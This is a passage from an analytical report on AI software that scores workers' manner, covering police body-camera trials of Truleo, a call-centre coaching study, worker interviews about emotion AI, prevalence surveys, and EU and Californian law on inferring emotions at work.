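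Two outcomes in two departments make four comparisons. If the software had no effect and each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of two or more false positives would be about 1.4 per cent. Comparing the officer and supervisor groups separately with the control group makes eight comparisons and raises that chance to about 6 per cent. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain both improvements. It could more easily explain why each department improved on only one measure, since a real but modest effect often fails to reach statistical significance.

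The consent decree is another possible explanation. Aurora's officers already had outsiders examining their conduct, so they had more reason to avoid a low score. But the trials covered only one department with a decree and one without. The two also differed in their state, their leadership and probably how their officers spoke to people before the trials, so the results can't show which difference mattered.

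Adams also says in the interview that the effects depended on who received the results. Giving feedback directly to officers did more to increase explanation, whereas giving it through a supervisor did more to reduce insults and threats. This is roughly what theories of monitoring predict. A supervisor can punish an officer for swearing at a driver, so deterrence should work on it. Explaining a stop well is a habit that an officer can practise using a dashboard, without anyone else watching.

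This contrast is weaker than it sounds. The gain in explanation came from Richland and the fall in bad language from Aurora, so comparing officers with supervisors also partly compares the two departments. Adams does not say how large the gaps between the groups were, or whether a low score could lead to discipline. If it could, the officers with private dashboards may also have been thinking about their supervisors.

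### Scores as both treatment and evidence

Truleo's scores were both the feedback that officers received and the main measure of whether the feedback worked. Random assignment partly solves this problem. If the software misinterprets officers' speech equally often in every group, its errors make the comparison less precise but don't favour one group. Such errors matter because automated ratings can differ a good deal from human ones. In *Artificial intelligence in police research*, a rival program's scores matched human coders' scores only loosely.

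Random assignment can't correct for officers learning the scoring rules, because only those who receive feedback have much chance to learn them. NHPR reports that some officers told the researchers they were deliberately playing by Truleo's rules. Adams asked whether it matters if there is no "true change of heart". It may not matter to drivers, because an explanation is useful to them whatever the officer's motive. The Stanford analysis of traffic stops gives this view some support, since it linked officers' opening with an order and no reason to worse outcomes for drivers.

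That reply works only if officers who learn the rule explain more, rather than just use more words. Suppose an officer makes 100 stops a month and gives a reason in 80 of them, 30 of which run to more than 25 words. With Truleo, the number of long explanations rises by 80 per cent, to 54. If half of the 24 extra ones are short reasons that the officer has padded, the number of drivers who get a reason rises by only 15 per cent, from 80 to 92. The caption-writing experiment suggests that padding is a real risk.

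Aurora's fall in bad language is better evidence of improved treatment than Richland's result, because an officer who stops insulting people to protect a score has still stopped insulting them. Officers could still express contempt through tone or mute the camera, although departments can have the software flag muting.

Researchers could check for padding by having people rate recordings without knowing which officers had received feedback. They could also look at outcomes that Truleo doesn't score, such as complaints. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, calls for independent testing of the product's claimed benefits before policymakers adopt it. Such testing is difficult while departments keep their results private. Truleo's chief executive, Anthony Tassone, told ProPublica that the vast majority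 of departments using the software would not publish the results, under pressure from unions and their own managers.

### The Arizona trial

White and Aili Malm, of Arizona State University, ran a six-month trial in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, which had just under 100 officers between them. They compared officers randomly assigned to Truleo with the rest on Truleo's own professionalism ratings and on uses of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations.

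*AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers with Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that pooled the two departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons.

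Such corrections are necessary because the more outcomes a study tests, the more likely it is to find an effect by chance. Six outcomes in two departments make 12 tests. If Truleo had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A correction requires stronger evidence from each test, and the pooled fall in force did not reliably meet that standard.

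The study was also small. With about 50 officers in each group and one average per officer, a difference would have to exceed half a standard deviation for researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They would probably miss a smaller improvement. The professionalism result therefore doesn't contradict the one from Richland, though it adds only a little support.

White and Malm's team also used Bayesian methods, which estimate how probable an effect is instead of testing whether it passes a threshold. They argue that researchers should consider what police practitioners regard as a meaningful change. That is a good reason to run a larger trial but a weaker reason to buy the software, and it doesn't help show that an individual officer's score is right. White's project includes a third, much bigger agency, the Arizona Department of Public Safety.

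Use of force is still the most interesting outcome in these trials, because an officer can't improve it by talking for longer. Truleo reports larger gains elsewhere. According to Open Vallejo, a case study on the company's website credits the software with a 36 per cent drop in uses of force in Alameda and a 30 per cent drop in unprofessional language. But before-and-after figures like these can't separate the software's effect from that of a new chief, new training or a quiet year.

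Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the Arizona study, has also given money to Truleo and to local governments that want to use it. The published results are not favourable enough to Truleo to suggest that this funding influenced them. White gave a more enthusiastic account shortly before the trial ended, saying that officers knew exactly what to say to get the praise emails and that some were explaining more as a result. He considered this an important change in behaviour, but it could equally mean that officers had learned which phrases earned praise.

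### Why three police forces stopped using Truleo

Aurora stopped using Truleo before the trial's results came out. The city chose not to renew its one-year, $250,000 contract, which ended in March 2024. The reason is unclear. ProPublica reports that the city's attorneys had persuaded the council to approve the contract a year earlier by arguing that it would speed up compliance with the consent decree.

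The software had also lost its main advocate by then. Art Acevedo, the interim chief when the department adopted it, had once worked for Truleo, according to CBS News' *Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*, though he said discussions with the company had begun before he arrived. He left on 22 January 2024, the date announced in the City of Aurora's *Chief Acevedo to Depart Aurora Police Department* (2024). His departure may have made renewal less likely, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

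The role of unions is much clearer in Seattle. The police department had been trialling Truleo since 2021 and renewed its contract for two years at $400,000 on 15 January 2023. News reports about the software appeared around the end of that month, and the department cancelled on 7 February. In Carter's *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*, the department cites "labor concerns" and the city council's apparent lack of interest. Mike Solan, president of the Seattle Police Officers Guild, had accused the department of spying on officers and breaking its agreement with the union.

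Some officials later questioned the department's decision to cancel Truleo. On 23 January, a body camera had recorded the guild's vice-president laughing on the phone to Solan about a young woman whom another officer had struck and killed. The recording became public only months later. Joel Merkel, who co-chaired a police oversight commission, called the timing suspicious, though the press coverage and the guild's complaint gave the department enough reason to cancel. Both the guild and the local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union had raised privacy concerns about Truleo, but the ACLU said it found the cancellation troubling.

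In January 2022 the Vallejo police union sent the chief, Shawny Williams, a grievance and a demand to stop, objecting that the city had introduced Truleo's software without consulting it. Williams offered to meet the union, but the opposition continued. In late October a Truleo representative wrote to the deputy chief, Jason Ta, to point out that supervisors had yet to review incidents the software had flagged. Ta became interim chief less than a week later and cancelled the contract about a month after that.

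The union's influence in Vallejo is plausible, but much of the direct evidence comes from Truleo, which had just lost a customer. Automatic scoring also achieved little on its own, because the department did not review the recordings that Truleo flagged, even though the company could accurately advertise that it analysed every one.

Tassone and Solan broadly agree that the problem was how the forces dealt with their unions. Tassone said in 2023 that Seattle and Vallejo were the only forces to have cancelled, and that neither had sat down with its union to explain the benefits. Solan told NPR that he did not oppose Truleo but wanted to negotiate its use in the union contract. This account suits both men, because it lets the vendor blame how the product was introduced and lets the union leader appear reasonable. In Vallejo, the union had also objected to an interim police auditor because the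 city had not properly consulted it, so demanding consultation may have been partly a way to resist oversight.

Negotiation could have produced limits on the use of recordings, such as Philadelphia's ban on disciplining officers over spot checks, which the city's police union sought. The cancellations left a gap in the evidence. If Aurora had kept measuring officers' language after March 2024, researchers could have seen whether the improvement outlasted the software. The improvement should have faded if officers had watched their language only because of the dashboard.

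### A call centre where trainers saw the scores

Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues (2025), in *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity*, studied a use of AI that changed much less of the working day. A large financial asset manager in Western Europe had 147 call-centre agents in five teams. Every two weeks on average, most agents had a one-to-one session with a trainer, who was a former agent and worked with only one team. Before the firm introduced the AI, the trainer picked three recent calls to discuss, about 1.5 per cent of the nearly 200 calls an agent took each month.

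The firm then gave trainers data on all of their agents' calls. Its software labelled each transcript with the topic, good and bad communication techniques, and the time spent speaking, in silence or on hold. The firm defined all the labels in advance. Trainers saw the results on dashboards and decided what to share with agents, who never had direct access.

Two teams' trainers began using the data in May 2023, two more teams' trainers in July, and the fifth team's in November. The software had analysed everyone's calls all along, so the researchers could compare changes over time between agents whose trainers had the data and those whose trainers did not. If one team's average call fell from 640 seconds to 570 after its trainer got the data, while a team without the data fell from 500 to 490, the estimated effect would be a cut of 60 seconds, because the first team's calls would probably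 have shortened by 10 seconds anyway.

In their preferred analysis, the researchers estimated that calls became 60 seconds shorter, a reduction of about 9 per cent. Other versions of the analysis gave 11 and 14 per cent, and the researchers summarise the effect as 10 per cent. About half the time saved was speaking time and more than a third was time on hold. Calls became 17 per cent shorter for agents with up to four months' experience and 7 per cent shorter for the others. Newer agents got better at topics they had found difficult, presumably because trainers could now see which topics those were.

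Handling time is a better outcome than Truleo's professionalism score, because a clock measures it and agents can't change it by learning preferred phrases. But shorter calls aren't necessarily better service. The firm already wanted calls to average less than 600 seconds, so trainers had a reason to push for speed, and agents could have met the target by hurrying callers. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5 per cent, which is evidence against hurrying, but the rise was only marginally significant and customers rated only about 7 per cent of calls.

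Whether communication style improved depends more on the firm's own definitions. Among agents with more than four months' experience, use of filler words such as "um" fell by 5 percentage points, diminutives such as "info" by 3, and hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" by about 4. Fewer fillers probably make a conversation clearer, but fewer hedges are better only if the agent is sure of the answer. A confident mistake about someone's pension could be costly. The study does not measure whether the answers were correct or whether callers had to ring again, because the firm kept no record of how many queries agents resolved.

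Fouarge and colleagues similarly interpret silence as a breakdown in the conversation that probably reflects beginners' mistakes. That is reasonable for many calls, but these agents also spoke to relatives of clients who had died, and a long pause in those calls may be the same kind of listening that the legal adviser offered a crying caller. A trainer who listens to the recording can tell the difference. Silence fell by about six seconds on average, which was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that agents were avoiding pauses.

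The main statistical weakness is the small number of teams. The researchers calculated the uncertainty in their estimates as though each agent responded separately, but the firm introduced the data team by team. If one trainer improved for an unrelated reason, the whole team would improve. With only four treated teams, the true margin of error is probably wider than the reported one. The results held up when the researchers compared the May teams only with the July teams, which worked at a distant site and did not yet have the data.

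In interviews, trainers and agents said they liked the system. They had sometimes disagreed about whether the three chosen calls were typical, and data on every call gave both sides more evidence. But agents can dispute a label only if the trainer shows it to them. Fouarge and colleagues do not report whether line managers could see the dashboards, or what the firm had promised staff about pay and discipline. They also did not measure stress, so we can't tell from the study whether the shorter calls put more strain on agents.

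### Who received the results

The police trials and the call-centre study differ in who received the software's output and how independent the evidence of improvement was.

| Setting | Who received the results | Main change | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora and Richland, officer group | The officer | Larger gains in explanation | Truleo's scores |
| Aurora and Richland, supervisor group | A supervisor, who passed them on | Larger falls in insults and threats | Truleo's scores |
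| Apache Junction and Casa Grande | Officers by email, supervisors by flag | No significant gain in professionalism; less force in one department | Truleo's scores and several other outcomes |
| European call centre | A trainer, who chose what to share | Calls about 9 per cent shorter | Call timings |

Only Adams and colleagues varied the recipient within the same workplace, so comparisons between the other rows mix the effect of the recipient with those of the job, the country and the task. The call-centre trial does at least show that performance can improve when workers never see their own scores. Its trainers acted as filters, which Fouarge and colleagues suggest spares agents from information overload and from blindly following a machine's instructions. They point out that the gain is close to the 8.5 per cent cut in chat time that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found when customer-service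 workers used AI directly. An employer can apparently get a similar benefit without showing workers cues on screen.

A trainer who uses a dashboard still has power over the call-centre agent, and a police officer with a private dashboard still works for the department that bought it. A trial with teachers could separate coaching from supervision more cleanly, because teachers spend most of the day with no colleague in the room. A school could record lessons and send an analysis of each teacher's questions to that teacher alone. If the teachers who received it changed how they taught, fear of the head teacher could not explain the change, provided they believed that the head teacher couldn't see the results. The researchers would also need a measure that the software doesn't supply, such as pupils' work marked by someone who doesn't know which teachers had the feedback. Fouarge and colleagues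 mention education as a field where their results may apply, but they mean data that helps teachers tailor their instruction, not scores for how teachers speak.

Telling workers that feedback comes from AI may also change its effect. In the European call centre, trainers showed agents some of the AI's charts, so agents got better information and learned its source at the same time. To separate the two effects, a firm would have to give two groups the same AI-based advice and tell only one where it came from. The caption writers and job applicants behaved differently for an AI judge, which suggests that the source matters.

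A firm that hides the source may get a cleaner experiment or perhaps temporarily better performance, but it risks losing the system once staff find out. Solan said that Seattle's guild did not know about Truleo during the two years the department used it. The department cancelled the contract four days after the technology news site GeekWire published its story on the programme.

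## Interviews and surveys of monitored workers

The trials with police and call-centre agents recorded what workers did while software scored them, but seldom how they felt about it or what they hid. Researchers can ask about both in interviews and surveys, but must then rely on people's own accounts, and people with a grievance may be more willing to take part.

### Performing the required feeling

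Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each in 2021. Emotion AI is their term for software that infers emotions. Six of the workers knew their employers used it: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine imagined that monitoring they already worked under, such as security cameras, could also detect their emotions.

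The interviewees accepted that employers care how staff behave towards customers, but objected to software guessing at the feelings behind that behaviour. Several compared those feelings to medical information. A social worker said she didn't mind a staff survey about her feelings, because she could choose whether to answer. Software that infers feelings from her writing or body takes that choice away, even when it guesses wrong, because she can't control what her employer believes about her.

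Many of these workers were already performing emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. Software makes this requirement harder to escape. One customer service representative said that the system prompted her to smile more when it judged her not perky enough, and that everything counted against her metrics.

One teacher's employer analysed her voice and face during remote lessons. She learned to control both, partly to keep the system from revealing her dislike of an automated lesson plan. Roemmich and her colleagues conclude that workers display the required emotions to protect their privacy as well as to satisfy their employer. If so, the system's scores partly measure how well workers hide their feelings. An employer who wanted to know whether teachers liked the lesson plan would have learned more by asking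 them anonymously.

The same standard of cheerfulness can demand more of some workers than others. Two Black women in the study, a customer service representative and the healthcare aide, described staying positive with racist customers and patients while software monitored their manner. A low score on such a call could accurately reflect a strained voice and still be unfair, because the caller caused the strain.

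Interviews with six people can show that something happens but not how often. The interviewees may also have misunderstood what the software did, since employers explain so little. The researchers sensibly recruited people who were aware of workplace monitoring in general and avoided the words "AI" and "surveillance" unless an interviewee used them first. However, they sorted much of what they heard using an existing list of privacy harms, which is better suited to finding harms than benefits. A factory team leader still saw one possible benefit, that detecting tiredness could prevent accidents, but she worried that software would misread her face as stern, as people already did.

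In her UMSI article, Nazanin Andalibi, one of the interviewers, describes a larger survey that found similar worries. Of 395 respondents, 51 per cent raised privacy concerns and 33 per cent feared that employers would use the inferences to make unjust decisions about their jobs. Thirty-two per cent expected or had experienced no benefit to themselves. One respondent predicted spending so much energy on "masking", even when alone in an office, that their work would suffer. The researchers deliberately recruited 106 of the 395 from groups that might face more harm, such as transgender people and people with mental illness, so the percentages are not an unbiased estimate for all American workers.

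Workers are more relaxed about monitoring in general. *Watching the Workers*, published by the human resources association SHRM, cites surveys by the research firm Gartner in which the share of workers comfortable with their employer monitoring their email and computer use rose from 10 per cent in 2015 to 30 per cent in 2018. More than half were comfortable if the employer explained its reasons. But in a separate poll that SHRM cites, 56 per cent objected to the monitoring of personal interactions. An explanation may make workers accept computer logs but not software that analyses how they talk.

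### From coaching to dismissal

The teacher said her employer used the emotion data to "coach" staff, telling them they weren't expressing themselves the right way and might not be rehired. A call-centre worker in the same study described a colleague whose performance review combined video-based emotion tracking with other data. The review suggested that the colleague was dissatisfied, and managers began to doubt the colleague's ability to do the job.

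The healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague who had not told their employer about the pregnancy. The system detected negative emotions, and managers said she was not warm enough with patients. She felt forced to disclose the pregnancy to explain the readings. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. The aide's account is second-hand, and the employer might describe the events differently. If it is accurate, the woman could contest the judgment only by revealing private information, and doing so didn't save her job.

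Consent offered workers little protection. Of the six who knew about the software, only one said his employer had asked for consent. He and his colleagues felt they had to sign to keep their jobs, and a colleague who refused had to leave. Individual workers have little bargaining power in that position, although unions have sometimes influenced how employers monitor calls.

An audit manager in the study, whose employer did not use emotion AI as far as she knew, thought it would be useful. She recalled having to dismiss a woman without cause, and said the software could supply "concrete data" to "build a case" in a similar situation. She also hoped it would detect excessive emotion in women at work. Her remarks are hypothetical, but they show how a manager could want data collected for well-being or coaching.

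Some designers intend the same use from the start. Karen Boyd and Andalibi analysed 86 patent applications for emotion AI in the workplace. According to the UMSI article, the applicants promised to support employees' well-being, improve safety and raise productivity, but also to help with decisions such as promoting and firing people. Applicants gain by describing every use they can think of, and many patented inventions never become products, so the applications are evidence of intent, not deployment. They still weaken the argument that discipline is always an unforeseen misuse of a tool built for support.

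How employers use monitoring seems to affect workers' health. *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2024) reports a survey of American workers. Those under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unhealthy or unsafe speed, and more injuries in the past year. The survey found no apparent link between monitoring and poor health when employers used it to support workers, for example to protect their safety or improve their performance. The link was much stronger when employers used it to discipline workers or discourage them from speaking up.

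This result gives more support to the vendors' claim that coaching is harmless than the German survey did, which found that a developmental purpose gave no consistent protection. But the difference may come from the workers themselves. Two agents under the same system could describe it differently because one has a kind manager and the other has just received a warning, and the second is likely to be more anxious anyway. Workers can also only report the uses they know about, so a score used only for coaching so far counts as supportive, even though a manager could later use it in a disciplinary meeting.

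### Complying, altering and resisting

*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms, in three waves. Perceived surveillance reduced workers' trust and sense of fairness and increased their privacy concerns. Those attitudes then influenced whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, try to change how it worked on them, or resist it.

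The researchers were particularly interested in decontextualisation, which means judging people from data without the circumstances that produced it. Where workers perceived more of it, surveillance did more damage to trust and fairness but raised fewer privacy concerns. This is plausible, because a bare number reveals little about a person and is easy to misinterpret. Employers therefore face an awkward choice, because a fairer score requires a more intrusive system. To score the legal adviser's forty seconds of silence fairly, the system would need to know that the caller was crying, and perhaps that the adviser had recently lost a parent.

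The study surveyed crowdworkers three times instead of once, which helps to show which attitude came first. However, it measured their intentions rather than their actions. Crowdworkers can also usually switch to another client's tasks more easily than employees can change jobs, so an employee who wants to resist may comply instead.

ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes Lannie Duong, a clinic pharmacist who worked with patients who had conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, often through an interpreter. Her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, and asked in performance evaluations why she took so long. The recorded times were presumably correct, but they didn't show how many conversations needed translating. Duong says she felt "not trusted", went on medical leave and later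 lost her job. She had also begun helping to organise a union, but her account doesn't establish why the employer dismissed her.

Pressure from an accurate measure can also distort decisions that it doesn't cover. *How Companies Use Tech to Track Workers* (Steele, 2020) describes Trevor, a 25-year-old trucker whose lorry had an electronic logging device. American law has required these devices for long-haul drivers since 2017, to enforce limits on driving hours. Trevor was five minutes short of the driving time he needed to get home, and if he ran out he would have to sleep at a truck stop. He took a bend too fast, though within the speed limit, and the lorry left the road. He escaped with bruises. One crash can't show that the devices make roads more dangerous, since they are meant to keep exhausted drivers off the road and drivers also hurried before the devices existed. But the crash is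 an example of what the multitask argument predicts, because the device counted every minute and nothing measured how safely he took the bend.

Other workers find ways to fool the measure. Brian Kropp of Gartner recalled in WorkLife (2022) that Barclays once put sensors on chairs to detect whether anyone was sitting there, and bankers discovered they could fool the sensors with books. Fooling software that rates tone takes more effort because an agent has to sound cheerful for a whole shift, which can be as tiring as complying.

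### How many employers judge manner

Andalibi's UMSI article states that over 50 per cent of large American employers use emotion AI to infer their employees' internal states, but the source for this claim doesn't support it.

The article links the claim to a Gartner page on the future of employee monitoring. Gartner counted employers that monitored staff in "nontraditional ways", which, according to SHRM, included analysing the text of emails, logging computer use and tracking employees' movements. About 30 per cent of large employers did at least one of these in 2015 and 46 per cent in 2018, and Gartner projected well over 50 per cent for the following year. Steele gives the sample as 239 large corporations and the 2018 figure as 50 per cent. IAPP's *Employers continue efforts to monitor staff in the workplace* reports that the practices Gartner counted in 2018 included using data on employees'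 movements (22 per cent of companies), monitoring work computers (17 per cent) and examining calendars and Outlook data (16 per cent). None of these three practices requires inferring emotions. Some of the firms that analysed email text may have looked for sentiment, but they would be only part of the total.

A second Gartner figure may have added to the confusion. Roemmich and colleagues cite a 2021 forecast, from a series called "Maverick" research, that 50 per cent of American employers would be using emotion AI by 2024 to monitor employees' mental well-being. The forecast isn't evidence that employers went on to buy the software.

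Gartner's own figures for ordinary monitoring are also hard to reconcile. Kropp told WorkLife that about 30 per cent of medium and large organisations had tracking systems before the pandemic and more than 60 per cent had them by 2022. The pre-pandemic figure is well below the 46 or 50 per cent reported for 2018, perhaps because it included smaller firms or a narrower set of tools. In a more recent Gartner survey, reported in IT Brew's *When monitoring employees be ready to answer why* (2026), 69 per cent of employees said their organisation monitored them and 35 per cent said it examined their activity on work devices. According to Gartner's *How employee productivity monitoring has evolved*, most monitoring products detect time spent on tasks, for example through log-ins or mouse movements, which is not a clear indicator of performance.

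The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool, one of which monitors the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails. The overall rates in the table below come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The rates for monitoring conversations come from *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

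| Firms using the tools, according to managers | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 tools | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Any monitoring tool | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Tools that monitor conversations and communications | 55% | 6% | 8% |

About six in ten American firms that monitor workers also monitor their conversations, compared with fewer than one in ten in the four European countries. The American figure is close to the claim about emotion AI, but it covers much more. The OECD's definition doesn't require AI and includes tools that only collect data. A firm that stores its calls in case of a dispute and a firm that scores every call for warmth would both count. The 55 per cent is therefore only a rough upper limit on the share of American firms that score the manner of calls and messages, and the real share is probably much lower.

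The American managers' answers look suspiciously uniform. More than three-quarters reported ten or more of the 15 tools, and very few reported fewer than eight. American firms may really use that many tools, or some managers may have ticked boxes for any software that could perform the task. But the gap between the United States and Europe in reported monitoring of conversations is too large for such over-reporting to explain easily. The OECD suggests that regulation, attitudes and consultation with workers may all contribute to lower adoption of tools that use more personal data.

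Other estimates for Europe are hard to compare because surveys across the European Union measure the adoption of algorithmic management inconsistently (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). To find out how many workers are scored on demeanour, a survey would have to ask employers whether software rates how individual staff speak or look, and whether a manager sees the rating. Asking workers would miss many cases, since workers whose employers hide the scoring would answer no.

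### Who is watched and who watches

Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told ABC News that more intrusive data collection tends to be tested on the workers with the least power. The interviews on emotion AI are consistent with this, since most of the six workers who knew about the software dealt with the public, although such workers may just be more aware of it. For monitoring more broadly, *AI Workplace Surveillance*, a policy brief from the Inland Empire Labor and Community Center at the University of California, Riverside, identifies transport and logistics workers as especially affected. Those workers face productivity tracking and quotas more than ratings of their manner.

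In the OECD survey, 28 per cent of managers who used algorithmic tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent could not follow the tools' logic. A worker who appeals to one of these managers may not get an explanation. Nearly two-thirds of firms said they consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, but TUAC notes that they mainly consulted managers.

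The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* describes a study of nine widely used monitoring platforms. According to ABC News, some common platforms passed names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. This doesn't show that they shared demeanour scores. If they did, a worker who got an employer to correct a score might still be unable to correct copies held by other companies.

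Some companies now sell software that can also monitor managers. *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses* (Dunham, 2026) describes tools from vendors such as Smarsh and Global Relay that use language models to scan emails, chats and meeting transcripts for bullying and harassment. An April 2026 poll of more than 1,300 American workers helps explain the demand. Six in ten said they had a toxic boss, and two-thirds said they had left a job because of one.

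The best argument for these tools is that bullying is often a pattern that no single victim can see. If a manager sends each of eight subordinates one humiliating message a month, each subordinate has a few messages that the manager could dismiss as a bad day, while the software can analyse all 96 sent in a year. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, makes a similar point to Dunham. The software can follow a manager's behaviour over years and across many subordinates, including exchanges that colleagues never witness. It could also give a complaint some weight without a frightened employee having to speak first.

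The software can't detect what happens in person, however, and a manager who knows about the scanning can keep insults to a closed office. To compares relying on it to judging a film from a few scenes, since harsh words might be a joke between friends or a manager setting a legitimate boundary. He would use the flags to decide what people should review, and he advises employers to ask vendors for error rates, ideally verified by outsiders, and for results across protected groups. This advice is sound for any demeanour score, and managers deserve the same protection from false scores as their staff.

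Software that scans for bullying managers also reads their subordinates' messages. It can flag anyone, and the employer decides which flags to pursue. A human resources department could use it to remove a bully, or to find the employee who has been complaining about one. Robert Hurley, who studies trust at Fordham University, told Dunham that employees are likely to believe in the benefits only if they already trust the organisation. Staff in workplaces with the worst bosses therefore have the most reason to doubt the tool.

 

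Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, describes *Bossware Comes to California*, a report that a coalition of research and labour organisations published in October 2026. The report draws on the experience of 25 Californian workers in fields such as healthcare, warehousing, software and cleaning, and names dozens of monitoring products. Víctor Sánchez of the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, a coalition member, called the secret tracking of workers' emotions one of the report's most frightening findings. He also said that some workers in the report lost their jobs and could not find out whom to speak to about it.

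The coalition campaigns for tighter rules and chose its witnesses, so its 25 accounts can't support its conclusion that such monitoring is widespread across industries. They are better evidence of how appeals fail, because a worker who can't find anyone to appeal to has lost the chance to contest the decision, however rare such cases are. The coalition wants workers to have the right to know when employers use these systems, to see and correct their data, and to appeal to a person who makes the decision. It regards the laws California has just passed on AI at work as only a start.

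## Laws and legal disputes over AI judgments of workers

Some of the Californian workers who lost their jobs could find nobody to appeal to, and recent laws in California and the European Union try to make employers provide someone. Suppose a company runs call centres in Dublin and Sacramento, and dismisses an agent in each after eight months of low scores for warmth. To contest the decision, each agent has to learn that software contributed to it, obtain the data, find out how the score was produced, put their case to someone with authority and get a remedy if the score was wrong. The law's support for these steps depends partly on the date, because several of the rules have not yet taken effect.

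| Rule | What it covers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Access to personal data; decisions made by software alone | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act: ban on emotion inference | Systems that infer emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Work organised through digital platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
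| California AB 1883 | AI surveillance that infers emotional states | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based on automated output | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act: duties on systems that evaluate workers | Human oversight, notice and record-keeping, among others | 2 December 2027 |

The AI Act classes software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, which imposes duties on both the vendor and the employer. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published nine days before that moved the date to December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment also clarified a grace period. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the new date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly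 changes the design. A call-scoring vendor that keeps replacing the language model inside its product may soon lose this protection, depending on what regulators count as significant.

### Bans on inferring emotion

The agents might first argue that the employer should never have produced the score. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

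The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban on inferring workers' emotions to inferences from biometric data, which is data about the body or its behaviour, such as a face, a voice or typing patterns. On this reading, a call centre breaks the law if it uses webcams and voice recognition to track its agents' anger, but not if its software infers emotion only from the wording of a text. A vendor could therefore argue that the ban does not cover a system that transcribes speech and asks a language model whether the agent showed empathy, although the result looks the same on a supervisor's dashboard.

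The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, also exclude physical states such as fatigue from its definition of emotion. Detecting a smile or a raised voice does not count as emotion recognition either, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. So the coffee cup icon that Cogito shows an agent who sounds tired is probably lawful, but a notice that the agent sounds bored is less likely to be.

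The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly, so an employer cannot use them to watch for burnout or general stress, or to protect its property. But its guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect the worker's assessment or promotion. This is a form of developmental use, but it is stricter than most vendors' descriptions of coaching because it depends on who can see the data. Its legal basis is weak, because the Act contains no exception for training and the guidelines do not bind courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could take a different view.

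The guidelines allow a call centre to track its customers' emotions, for instance to help agents deal with angry callers. This tracking could also reveal a good deal about the agents. If software marks 30 per cent of one agent's callers as angry by the end of the call and 10 per cent of a colleague's, a manager will draw conclusions about the agents even though no system has analysed their voices.

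California's AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", according to the signed text reproduced by the legislation tracker GovBuddy in *AB 1883* (2026). The act covers tools that collect communications as well as biometrics, so it appears to apply to the wording of emails and transcripts, which the Commission leaves out. It has no exception for training, though it allows tools used "to ensure safety". The act sets no start date, but California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

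AB 1883 does not define "emotional state". An employer could argue that its software rates professionalism, which is a manner rather than a feeling. A court would then have to decide whether "warm" describes how the agent spoke or how the agent felt. Burger King's count of polite words would probably survive both bans. Many demeanour scores may remain lawful, so workers will often depend on their rights to contest them.

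### Learning that software was involved

Under the GDPR, an employer must tell workers what personal data it collects and why. It must also tell them if software alone makes significant decisions about them. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

Budapest Bank used AI to analyse recorded customer-service calls, including the speakers' emotional state, to identify dissatisfied customers to call back and to assess its staff. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that the bank had not properly informed people about the analysis or justified it, although the bank's own impact assessment had identified the processing as high-risk. The authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €670,000) and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. It did so under data protection law, before the EU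 adopted the AI Act.

In Sacramento, the agent would learn of the software much later. SB 947 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026) requires the employer to give written notice when it announces a disciplinary or termination decision. The notice must state that the employer primarily relied on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and whom the employee can contact. By then, eight months would have passed in which the agent could have asked for the recordings or changed how she spoke to callers.

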